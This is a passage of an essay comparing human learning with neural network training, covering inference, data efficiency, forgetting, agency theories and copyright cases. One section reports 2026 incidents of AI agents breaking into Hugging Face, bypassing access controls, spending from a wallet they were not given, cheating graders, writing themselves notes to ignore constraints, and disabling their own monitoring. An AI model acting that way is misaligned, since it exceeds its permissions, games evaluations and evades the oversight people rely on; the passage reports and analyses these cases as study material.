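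In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how direct answers differ from reasoned ones. Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even if they have never compared the two. But someone who has just read that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe may have to go through the statements to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. The researchers call the first kind of inference geometric, because experience has arranged the items along something like a scale. They call the second kind algebraic, because it applies a general rule to whatever items the statements mention.

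Items that are far apart on a scale are easier to distinguish, so geometric inference should be more accurate for distant pairs. Algebraic inference should be less accurate for them because it needs more steps, which gives it more chances to go wrong.

Forty people first learned the order of seven items through feedback. When tested on those items, they were more accurate the further apart the items were in the order. When they had to reason from statements about new items, they were slower and less accurate for distant pairs. The researchers also asked 18 language models about familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and about the heights of invented people. In 15 of the models, accuracy likewise rose with distance for the familiar orderings and fell with distance for the invented people. The models also wrote more reasoning for distant pairs of invented people.

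Russin and colleagues also had people read statements that shuffled the true ranking of animals by weight. The participants then had to pick the heavier of two animals, going by what they had just read and not by what they already knew. People made more mistakes than when the statements were true, especially if the correct answer contradicted what they knew about the animals. Language models had similar trouble when they answered directly. When the statements reversed the true order, writing out more reasoning improved the models' accuracy in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

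The researchers also erased the pattern that encoded an item's rank in one of the models, Qwen3-32B. The model got worse at answering directly about familiar facts but could still reason from statements. When they disabled 32 of the components it used to read the statements, it got worse at reasoning, but its direct answers hardly changed. A single network can therefore have two largely separate ways of reaching an answer, of which only direct answering resembles intuition.

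This is a problem for anyone who equates networks with Smolensky's intuitive processor. A language model that answers at once matches that processor reasonably well, but one that writes out its reasoning also does some of what Smolensky attributed to the conscious rule interpreter. He thought a rule had to stay stable while someone interpreted it, and the text a model has already written provides that stability. These experiments don't suggest that the model is conscious of the text.

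Defenders of the comparison can reply that the written reasoning rests on intuition too, because the network produces each word from its weights and the text so far, without consulting a further rule about which word to write. That is true, but it does not distinguish networks from people, because Ryle's regress argument implies that people must also apply some rules without consulting others, however carefully they reason.

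Developers can also turn written reasoning back into something like habit. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small language model to multiply by writing out the intermediate steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing any steps, although training it on the answers alone had failed for numbers with more than four digits. This is close to what happened to Polanyi's learner driver and his manual.

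Reasoning can also get in the way of habit. In a 2006 experiment that Russin and colleagues discuss, people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning an ordering. They later did better than a comparison group on pairs they had not seen together. Each group had only 11 people, so this is weak evidence on its own. Russin and colleagues found a similar effect in small networks. During training, they disabled the parts that read the statements, and the networks learned the ordering better in their weights. Someone who works out every answer from the rules may therefore be slower to develop a feel for the subject.

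Language models start with habit and come to reasoning later, whereas the Dreyfuses' chess player starts with rules. A child learning her first language follows the same order as the models, since she picks up a great deal of language without written rules before she can follow one. But a language model's first stage of training doesn't contain only habit, because the text it learns to predict includes textbooks, proofs and arguments in which people wrote out their reasoning.

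## How much experience each needs, and how each changes with it

Children learn their first language from far fewer words than language models are trained on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. At that rate, a child has heard 24 to 84 million words by age 12. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) say in *Baby Scale* that modern language models are often trained on 1 to 10 trillion words, about 12,000 to 400,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

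This ratio measures how much text developers use, which may be much more than a model needs to learn a language. The text also covers law, chemistry and computer code, which children don't learn along with grammar. A test called BLiMP measures grammar alone, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model scores by giving the correct sentence the higher probability. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that Pythia-410m, a small model trained on roughly 230 billion words, scored 80.5%. GPT-BERT, a model designed to learn from little text, scored 81% after training on 10 million words, though such models are usually trained on the same text several times. On this test, a better design made up for a 23,000-fold difference in the amount of text.

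### Models with a child's share of words

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the winners with similar models. None scored higher than GPT-BERT on BLiMP, a test of grammar, where it reached 86% with 100 million words, compared with about 90% for people.

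The models did much worse on the grammar that linguists argue about most. To turn "the boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. Someone who had heard only simple sentences, such as "the boy can swim", might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, and would then say "Is the boy who sleeping can swim?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear fits countless grammars, so they must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and that more text within that limit didn't help. Children have adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

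Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models do not refute Chomsky, contrary to what some researchers had claimed. The models don't prove him right either, because a better design might succeed where these failed, as GPT-BERT did on easier grammar.

Small models also learn very little about the world. In September 2026, ten of the best entries in the 10-million-word track scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5% (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). With 100 million words, the best score on a different test of basic world knowledge was 59.5%, where guessing would give 50% (*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026).

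These contests use a mixture of text, including film subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles. Feng and colleagues instead used transcripts of what children heard at home, recorded by cameras they wore between 6 and 36 months of age. They trained one model on the transcripts from all 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million words and pieces of words. This model scored 67% on a grammar test with a simple vocabulary and 50% on world knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Models trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55% on grammar.

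The cameras recorded only a small part of each child's day, so those scores don't show how much a model could learn from a child's full experience. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used a larger collection of 4.67 million words, but a young child may hear tens of millions.

A model trained on pictures as well as words can learn from surprisingly little experience. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes an earlier model that learned to connect words with the things they name from 61 hours of recordings, taken from a camera that one child wore between 6 and 30 months of age. If the child was awake 12 hours a day, 61 hours is less than 1% of the child's waking time over that period.

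### A head start, and more than words

Evolution may explain part of the gap by giving children a head start, because a network may have to learn from text what a child never needs to learn. The ratio of words may therefore be a poor measure of how efficiently each learns. It is hard to say how much of the gap this head start explains, because nobody knows which constraints children are born with.

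Children also get more than words. A parent who says "ball" is often holding one out, and the child can grab it, drop it and ask for it back. But sight can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind learn to talk too.

Adding pictures and conversation to a small model's training has had disappointing results so far, though it should help if these are what make children efficient. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 2024 track for text with pictures beat the organisers' own models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. In another track, small models learned partly from a larger model's feedback on what they wrote. The organisers concluded that this was not yet as effective as training on text alone.

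Captioned pictures and a larger model's corrections are poor substitutes for a child's surroundings and a parent, so these results do not refute the reply. More telling, Bazin and colleagues found that training on speech addressed to children gave models no consistent advantage over training on Wikipedia. They infer that children and models learn differently, perhaps because children respond to something that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking. If so, richer experience would close the gap only for a model that could use it.

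### Children get faster

A toddler may hear the word "book" thousands of times before she says it. A few years later she may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank (2026) uses this example in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* to introduce the idea that children learn words from less exposure as they gain experience. The paper reports no such acceleration in language models, a difference that a simple count of words would not show.

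Frank studied 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, using checklists on which parents marked the words their child said. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word depend on her age, t:

odds ∝ t^κ

The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If every month of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by a quarter between the ages of 20 and 25 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds rise more than tenfold over those five months.

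He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words from recorded conversations with children, and tracked how well the models predicted each word. The models' values of κ were close to 1. They kept improving, but they didn't get better at learning from new text.

Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve as they grow, and because they use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. Some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at talking rather than at learning words, since parents reported what their children said. But κ is so far above 1 that better talking seems unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

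Large language models can quickly pick up a new word in context, such as an invented one that a user defines, but they need a lot of text to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that a mechanism the ability requires appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion words and pieces of words. Even the lower figure is more than 20 times what a 12-year-old has heard. The model also doesn't retain the new word after the conversation ends, whereas the child remembers the ibex.

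### Sending errors back through a brain

Back-propagation works backwards from the error in a network's output, so its correction to an early weight depends on the later weights. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in turn, the second weight is 3, and the output is too high by 1. Back-propagation multiplies that error by 3 before using it to correct the first weight.

A computer can look up the 3. In a brain, signals cross a connection in only one direction, so the error would have to return by a separate route with a matching strength. If the return connection had a strength of −3, the first connection would change in the wrong direction and the error would grow. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) says that researchers recognised this problem in the 1980s and long took it as evidence that brains can't use back-propagation. Timing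 was another difficulty, because a computer runs the network forwards and then sends the errors back, but a brain has no obvious pause for the second step.

Brains do have simpler error signals. Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so it can signal that things went better than expected without indicating which neurons helped. It was unclear whether individual neurons also receive their own corrections.

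Researchers normally can't tell what each neuron should do in a task. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) decided this themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other group turned it away. The mouse got a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target angle.

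As the mice learned, the researchers compared activity in each neuron's cell body with activity in its dendrites, the branches where many signals from other neurons arrive. While the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites were relatively more active in the helpful neurons and less active in the unhelpful ones. The difference reversed while the pattern was moving away. All six mice showed this effect. Suppressing the dendritic signals in other mice disrupted learning.

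Mark Harnett, who led the work, called this the first biological evidence that neurons in the cortex learn from individually tailored signals, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. It doesn't show that the cortex uses back-propagation. Unlike in the classical method, the signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the activity may help control the animal's behavior at that moment instead of changing connections. If so, suppressing it might have disrupted performance as well as learning.

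Other researchers have worked out how a brain could send detailed errors back through many stages. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortex in which some neurons carry predictions and others carry errors. They based the error neurons on evidence of responses in people, monkeys, mice and birds when what happened differed from what they expected. The simulation closely approximates back-propagation without separate forward and backward steps. The Bern researchers showed that forward and return connections in an artificial network can come to match even if each adjusts using only information available at that connection, though ordinary back-propagation was still more accurate.

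Simulations show only what a brain could do, but the old argument that a brain could not learn in anything like this way is now much weaker. Brains also have their own methods of learning. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes one that differs from the small, repeated corrections of gradient descent.

### Learning something new without losing the old

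People learn throughout their lives, but most language models keep the same weights after release. Part of the reason is practical. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model learn is that it loses its certification. People have tested a particular set of weights, checked it for dangerous behaviour and approved it for use, and if the weights change, those results describe a different model.

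The other reason is that new training can damage old abilities, as it did in the small networks that Russin and colleagues trained on one category at a time. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of this forgetting in language models to words that are rare or missing in the new text. Suppose developers take a model that writes good English and train it further on Korean. At each step, training raises the probability of the word that came next and lowers that of every other word. English words almost never come next in the Korean text, so training keeps lowering their probability.

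Each push is tiny, but a common training method called Adam magnifies it. Adam divides each correction by the typical size of recent corrections to the same weight. The result is 1 whether those corrections are all 0.001 or all 0.5. So a word that hardly matters to the new text can change as much as one that matters a lot.

Adjusting this part of the training method removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings the researchers tried. Training was unstable in the eighth. In one experiment with Korean text, combining the change with replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, removed about 80%. Trying to repair the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

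By late 2026, researchers could greatly reduce forgetting but not prevent it. They were also building systems that keep learning while in use. *CLaaS* (2026) describes one that trains a model on its own experience doing tasks and replays earlier experience to help it retain what it has learned. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file, though one of the eight steps in its argument is still unresolved.

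Forgetting is also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues found in controlled tasks that a model could recover its performance on familiar examples without recovering the ability to apply the same skill to new ones. A test that used only the familiar examples would have missed this loss.

Developers can avoid the problem by saving notes from a conversation and adding them to the model's later input. This helps the way a diary helps someone who can't form new memories. She can read about what she did yesterday, but reading about her piano practice doesn't make her play any better.

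People forget too, and few adults could pass all their old school exams. But an English speaker who spends a year studying Korean doesn't usually lose her English. If a neural network's skill survives new training only when someone keeps rehearsing it or adjusts the training method, that skill is less secure than most human skills.

### Choosing what to learn from

Children also have some control over what they experience. A toddler may turn towards a dog because it barked, and her father may say "dog" because he saw her turn. A model trained on her head-camera recordings gets the picture and the word together because the child took an interest in the dog. Feng and colleagues found that features of the conversation between child and adult were among the best predictors of how well a model would learn from a family's transcripts.

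Training can give a model a limited version of this control. The model that won the 2025 BabyLM award for language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and the training procedure chose which words to hide according to how hard they were for the model to predict. Bazin and colleagues report that arranging texts in an order chosen by people, such as from simple to complex, has not consistently helped language models. Choosing material according to the model's progress has had a much larger effect. But these models still learn from a fixed collection of text and can't ask questions to get information it lacks.

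When a model is trained by reward, its actions affect what happens next. If Michie's matchbox machine opened in a corner, it had to learn how to play from that position. A robot that pushes a cup in a simulated kitchen can observe whether the cup falls, and a model that writes a program can run it and read any error message.

Training by reward has not yet made small language models learn like children. In the winning entry in the 2025 BabyLM interaction track, a small model continued stories and a larger one scored the results for coherence, readability and creativity. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that dialogue was insufficient and, according to its full title, so was reward training inspired by child development.

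Reward also doesn't give a model needs. Harnett's mice liked sugar before training, and a baby needs food whatever its parents teach it. But a designer could reward a robot either for keeping its battery charged or for draining it, and the training would work equally well.

However, people can learn a skill they don't need. Reber's participants learned to sort strings of letters that meant nothing to them and that they would probably never see again. People's needs help explain what they choose to learn and why they keep going, but those needs don't seem necessary for learning a skill they can't explain.

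### Which differences bear on the comparison

How information about an error reaches a connection is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. A brain and a computer might work out similar corrections in different ways, just as two clerks can do the same addition, one with a pen and the other with an abacus. The difference in mechanism would matter to the comparison if it led them to learn different things from the same experience, and their mistakes are better evidence of that than their wiring.

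The fixed weights of a released model are a less important difference from human learning than they appear to be, because developers could keep training the model and often have good reasons not to. Forgetting is a more important difference, because it suggests that a network's abilities depend on one another in a way that a person's usually don't.

The difference between how much text a network needs and how much a child needs is a difference in how they learn, and we can infer little from it about the skill they end up with. Someone who took ten years to learn to ride a bicycle could still end up riding it without being able to explain how. The difference is therefore a weak objection to the claim that a trained network has something like tacit skill, but a much better one to the claim that it acquired that skill as a child does.

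The acceleration in children's learning is an even better objection to that second claim. A head start might explain why a child needs fewer words overall, but the children in Frank's study also learned more from each word as they grew, and his models did not. He tested only small models, though. One way to test whether large models also learn to learn would be to check whether they need fewer examples to store a new word in their weights late in training than they did earlier.

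## Whether learning could give a machine purposes or an unconscious mind of its own

A network that learned new words as efficiently as a child might still be only a tool, with no purposes or mind of its own. Two philosophical arguments support the view that it would be. Dretske argued in 1985 that the symbols in a computer mean nothing to the computer, but his later work offers a possible answer to this objection by treating learning as a source of meaning. John Searle argued that a thing that can't be conscious can't have unconscious mental states either, so "unconscious skill" would be the wrong name for what a network has.

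### How learning gives a state a job

Dretske began with things that carry information whether or not anyone uses it. A compass needle indicates magnetic north even if nobody looks at it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* points out that the needle is also selective. Although polar bears live in the far north, it doesn't indicate their habitat, because some live in zoos elsewhere. Dretske therefore thought that a simple way of being about something is common in nature.

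But a compass needle that turns towards a nearby magnet is wrong only because people use compasses to find north. Dretske needed states that have the job of indicating something even though no person gave them that job.

His answer, in the 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, was that learning can give a state such a job. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions:

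1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already goes into a particular state when a red pellet is in view. As the bird explores, it pecks at various things, and pecking while in this state brings tasty food, so a connection forms between the state and pecking. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no food and the connection would not have formed.

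The state now controls pecking because of what it indicates, so Dretske says it has acquired the function of indicating red pellets. In a very simple sense, the bird believes that there is a red pellet in front of it. If a red bead later puts the bird into the same state, the bird will peck at the bead by mistake, and this is a mistake whatever anyone else thinks.

Nerve cells trigger each peck, and how they do so can be explained without mentioning pellets. What the state indicates matters earlier in the explanation, as part of the reason those nerve cells are connected to pecking at all. In a pocket calculator, by contrast, the impulses are connected because an engineer connected them.

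The theory also seems to fit a network that learns by the delta rule. Suppose a single weight connects an input unit, which is either active (1) or inactive (0), to an output for "panda". The target is 1 for pictures of pandas and 0 for all others. The weight changes only on pictures for which the unit is active, and it settles near the fraction of those pictures that show pandas. If the unit is active only for pandas, the weight approaches 1. If it is active at random across a thousand equally common categories of picture, the weight settles near 0.001 and the unit has almost no influence. The unit gains control of the output because it indicates pandas, as Dretske's third condition requires.

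Butlin argues that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets all three conditions. If so, Dretske's charge against computers in general does not apply to AlexNet.

Dretske did not draw this conclusion. According to Butlin, he wrote in 1993 that genuine intelligence can't be artificial, because it has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in networks. The argument is reasonable when a programmer decides how a machine responds to each symbol, because the programmer's knowledge then explains the response. It is much weaker for a network that acquired its responses in training. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that designers could give even an ordinary machine states that are bound to acquire a meaning once it starts interacting with its surroundings.

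Developers can run thousands of copies of a trained network, and the theory can still apply to these copies even though none of them has learned anything itself. Each copy has its weights because of how the original learned, so the original's history still explains what the copy does. By contrast, Butlin accepts that if a perfect replica of an adult human emerged by chance from a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent, because it would have no history of learning.

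### Whether borrowed purposes can become one's own

Dretske also required that an explanation of thought not rely on anyone's attitudes, including other people's. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes his comparison with a candy recipe, which can't list candy as an ingredient. Relying on other people's attitudes would be making "one person's candy out of another person's candy". Critics could use this requirement against trained networks such as AlexNet, which learned from labels written by people who could already think about pandas.

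However, children also learn words from people who already know them, and nobody concludes that a child's thoughts about pandas belong to her parents. Dretske's requirement concerns what makes something a thought, which may differ from what caused it. A calculator's numerals stand for numbers only as long as people treat them that way, but the unit in the network would still control the output because of what it indicated during training, even if everyone forgot what a panda was.

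The loss is harder to explain away, because it determines what counts as success. Engineers chose to reward agreement with the labels, and they could have rewarded disagreement instead. The usual reply is that people didn't choose their standards of success either. A bird enjoys certain food because ancestors that enjoyed it left more offspring, and people have their basic desires for similar reasons.

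Dennett supported this reply with a story about a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry her hibernating body until then. The robot has to find its own energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years, so she gives it the ability to form plans that she can't foresee. If the robot's purposes are merely borrowed from her, Dennett argued, then people's purposes are borrowed from their genes, because evolution shaped human bodies as survival machines for genes.

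Critics can answer that genes have no purposes for an animal to borrow, whereas a machine can borrow its designer's. But it is unclear why a designer's purposes should prevent the thing she makes from having its own. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to help them herd, and a sheepdog's urge to herd is still its own.

The sheepdog seems to differ from AlexNet in that it gets something out of herding and becomes restless if it never gets the chance. Nothing comparable happens to AlexNet if its accuracy falls. The three conditions don't explain this difference, because they explain how a state comes to be about pellets but presuppose that the bird likes food. Dretske's theory is therefore a better answer to the charge that a network's symbols mean nothing than to the charge that its purposes belong to someone else.

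### Butlin's test for an agent

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet meets them, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but a heart also has a function without being an agent.

Butlin's solution depends on the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions affect the situation it faces. It is trained to get as much reward as possible over a series of steps, so it must sometimes do something that brings no immediate reward but makes a later one possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour.

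One method that produces it is Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward. Q(now) is the estimate for the action the system has just taken, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available in the new situation. γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

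Suppose a player can either take a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door with 10 points behind it. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error.

| Action | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Coin: 0.5 |
| Pick up the key, first time | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Key: 0 |
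| Open the door, first time | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Door: 5 |
| Pick up the key, second time | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | Key: 2.25 |

The key's estimate is now higher than the coin's could ever be, so the system will choose the key for what it leads to, even though picking it up has never earned a point. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people, used this method with the game score as its reward.

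On Butlin's account, something is an agent if and only if it has learned to choose some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. DQN qualifies, unlike AlexNet. A program that plans a route through a maze using a map its programmer supplied doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

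Butlin also denies that a network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves would be an agent. The copy might behave exactly as DQN does, but its training would have taught it only which move to make in each situation, and that training would not have been sensitive to where the moves led. Anyone who thinks that what a thing is depends on what it can do now will find this conclusion hard to accept. It follows from the idea that a thing's history determines its functions, which also lets Butlin say that a system whose weights no longer change is still an agent.

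Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during that training don't affect the text that comes next. Developers now also use rewards to train models on long tasks in which each step affects the next. Models trained this way seem to meet Butlin's conditions for agency.

It is less clear how much this establishes, because Michie's matchbox machine also seems to meet the conditions. Each of its moves affected the positions it faced later, and the beads rewarded moves that led to a win. Butlin says the account covers only minimal agency and doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The matchboxes can't do this, but a language model that compares several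 plans before acting arguably can. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, but asks whether such an agent could deserve praise or blame.

DQN's goal, in Butlin's sense, is a high score, and people chose the score as its reward. Butlin's test therefore separates systems that pursue something from systems that only respond, but it doesn't show that what they pursue matters to them.

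### What AI agents did in 2026

Some people see better evidence of machine agency in what AI systems have done without being asked. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

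These models got round obstacles in ways that helped to complete a task. This instrumental behaviour is good evidence that they are agents in Butlin's minimal sense. A dishwasher that floods the kitchen also does something its owner didn't want, but the flood serves no purpose.

It is much weaker evidence that the models had purposes of their own. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face had not chosen their goal. OpenAI had given them a hacking test with their usual safeguards reduced or removed, and Hugging Face held a set of the answers. The models cheated to get a good score. Similarly, the model that used the wallet was trying to finish the task it had been given.

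Training may also explain the cheating. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program still gives the reward when it fails to detect a cheat. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct.

If Bengio is right, these cases complicate the idea that a network's purposes come entirely from its designers. On Butlin's account, a learned behaviour's purpose depends on which of its effects preserved it during training. If a grader repeatedly rewarded cheating that it failed to detect, getting past the grader is part of the behaviour's purpose, even though the engineers wanted the opposite. Unlike a screwdriver, a trained agent can therefore have goals that none of its makers intended, although those goals may still matter no more to it than turning matters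 to a screwdriver.

The agents in the Hugging Face case set up a message board where they shared tips. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. This suggests the agents were strongly motivated to solve those tasks, but it might mean only that they didn't need help with the easy ones.

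During another model's training, OpenAI found 27 occasions when the model left itself notes to ignore its normal constraints. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, quotes one that included the instruction to "feel no obligation to be subservient". These notes are harder to explain as a shortcut to a particular answer. But people have written many stories about machines that rebel against their masters, and a model that learned from such text could produce these sentences without resenting anything. Models' reports about themselves are often poor evidence of what distinguishes them from other models, so a note like this needs support from the model's behaviour.

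ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as a possible cause of two later incidents, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Researchers would have better evidence that a model had a purpose of its own if it pursued the same outcome across many unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score and nothing in its instructions or past rewards favoured that outcome. They could test for this by changing the task and the reward separately and checking which outcome the model still pursued. Even a positive result would not show whether the model cared about the outcome, because a habit from training can also persist when it is no longer rewarded.

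### Searle's connection principle

Searle's connection principle is meant to rule out the view that networks have something like an unconscious mind even if they have no purposes. Under this principle, a state can be an unconscious mental state only if it could become conscious. *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality* (González Castán, 1999) quotes a wording in which an unconscious state that is about something must be "in principle accessible to consciousness".

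Searle counts a sleeping woman's belief that Paris is the capital of France as mental because she could wake up and think about it. The fatty insulation around her nerve fibres also affects how she thinks, but Searle doesn't count it as mental because it could never become one of her thoughts.

Searle's main argument starts from the fact that people think about things in particular ways. Someone who has never heard of chemical formulas can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance. When she is conscious of the desire, it is a desire for water. When she is not, only brain activity is occurring, and Searle thinks no description of her nerve cells can determine which of the two she wants. He concludes that the unconscious state is a desire for water only because it can produce a conscious one. As Smith (1999) puts this view in *John Searle*, unconscious states are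 mental only because they can cause conscious ones.

If Searle is right, a network that can't be conscious has no unconscious mind either, just as a stone can't be asleep because it can't be awake. His principle doesn't settle whether networks are conscious.

The principle also narrows what counts as mental in people. A cyclist can become aware that she is leaning, but she may never be able to notice the process in her brain that relates her lean and speed to her steering. If she can't, Searle would say that this process is mere brain activity and not part of her mind. Much of her skill at cycling would therefore not be mental, although her conscious wish to get home is.

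### States that nobody could become aware of

Many psychologists and linguists reject this consequence, because some of their best explanations rely on states that nobody could become aware of. Chomsky, for example, holds that English speakers form questions correctly because they have an internal grammar. Linguists discover its principles by comparing sentences, and even a linguist who knows a principle is not aware of using it when she speaks.

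In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed a separate category for such states, which he called subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". People can't become aware of them, and they are largely cut off from a person's other reasoning. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a grammatical rule, and she reads that a particular theory is false if English has that rule. If she believed that English had the rule, she would conclude that the theory is false. The stored rule doesn't lead her to this conclusion, although it guides her judgment of the sentences she hears.

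Stich therefore agreed with Searle that these states are not ordinary beliefs, but still thought they belonged in psychology. His distinction also applies to the model that added 36 and 59. Whatever the model did with the last digits guided its answer but was not available when it explained the sum.

Searle can insist that the grammar is only a feature of the brain that happens to produce grammatical speech. But it is hard to say what "in principle" excludes. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block imagines "More Conscious People", who are much like us but are aware of the unnoticed rule that makes "ng" sound different in "finger" and "singer". If such people are possible, then perhaps the rule is accessible in principle after all, and the connection principle rules out very little. If the principle instead means that a particular person must be able to become aware of the rule, then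 whether a state counts as mental could depend on a minor detail of how her brain is connected.

Another objection to Searle's argument about water and H₂O is that something can pick out one thing rather than another without being conscious. A compass, for example, indicates magnetic north without indicating the habitat of polar bears. But this answers Searle only in part. Wherever there is water there is H₂O, so anything that indicates one also indicates the other, yet a person can still think of them differently. Supporters of Dretske would have to explain this finer distinction another way, perhaps by the different roles the two thoughts play in the person's reasoning.

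*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* replies to Searle using the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, which explains how a state can be about something without appealing to consciousness. On such a theory, a state's history of selection or learning can determine what it is about, much as the history of hearts determines that they are for pumping blood. If this is right, there could be mental states that can never become conscious. The theory also raises the problem about trained networks again, because they too have a history of learning.

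Someone who accepts both this reply and Dretske's account of learning has a good reason to say that some states in a trained network are about things. That isn't yet a reason to say that the network has a mind, because having a mind may require many such states working together, or may require that something matters to the network. Someone who agrees with Searle will deny that any of the network's states are about things unless the network could be conscious.

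Neither of them has to give up the comparison between training and human skill, as long as it compares processes. Researchers can test how alike practice and training are, and how alike the resulting mechanisms are, without knowing whether either mechanism is mental. "Unconscious" is a misleading word here because it suggests that someone could have been aware of the process. "Tacit" is safer if it means only that a system has an ability it can't fully describe.

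## How courts have used the comparison with human learning

Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for copying their work to train models. Judges have had to compare training with human learning because some of these cases depend partly on whether training a model on a book is like a person reading it.

Copyright lets authors control who copies their books but not who reads them. Someone who reads a borrowed novel makes no copy, whereas a developer has to copy a text several times to train a model on it. American developers usually defend this copying as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

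### Alsup and the schoolchildren

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

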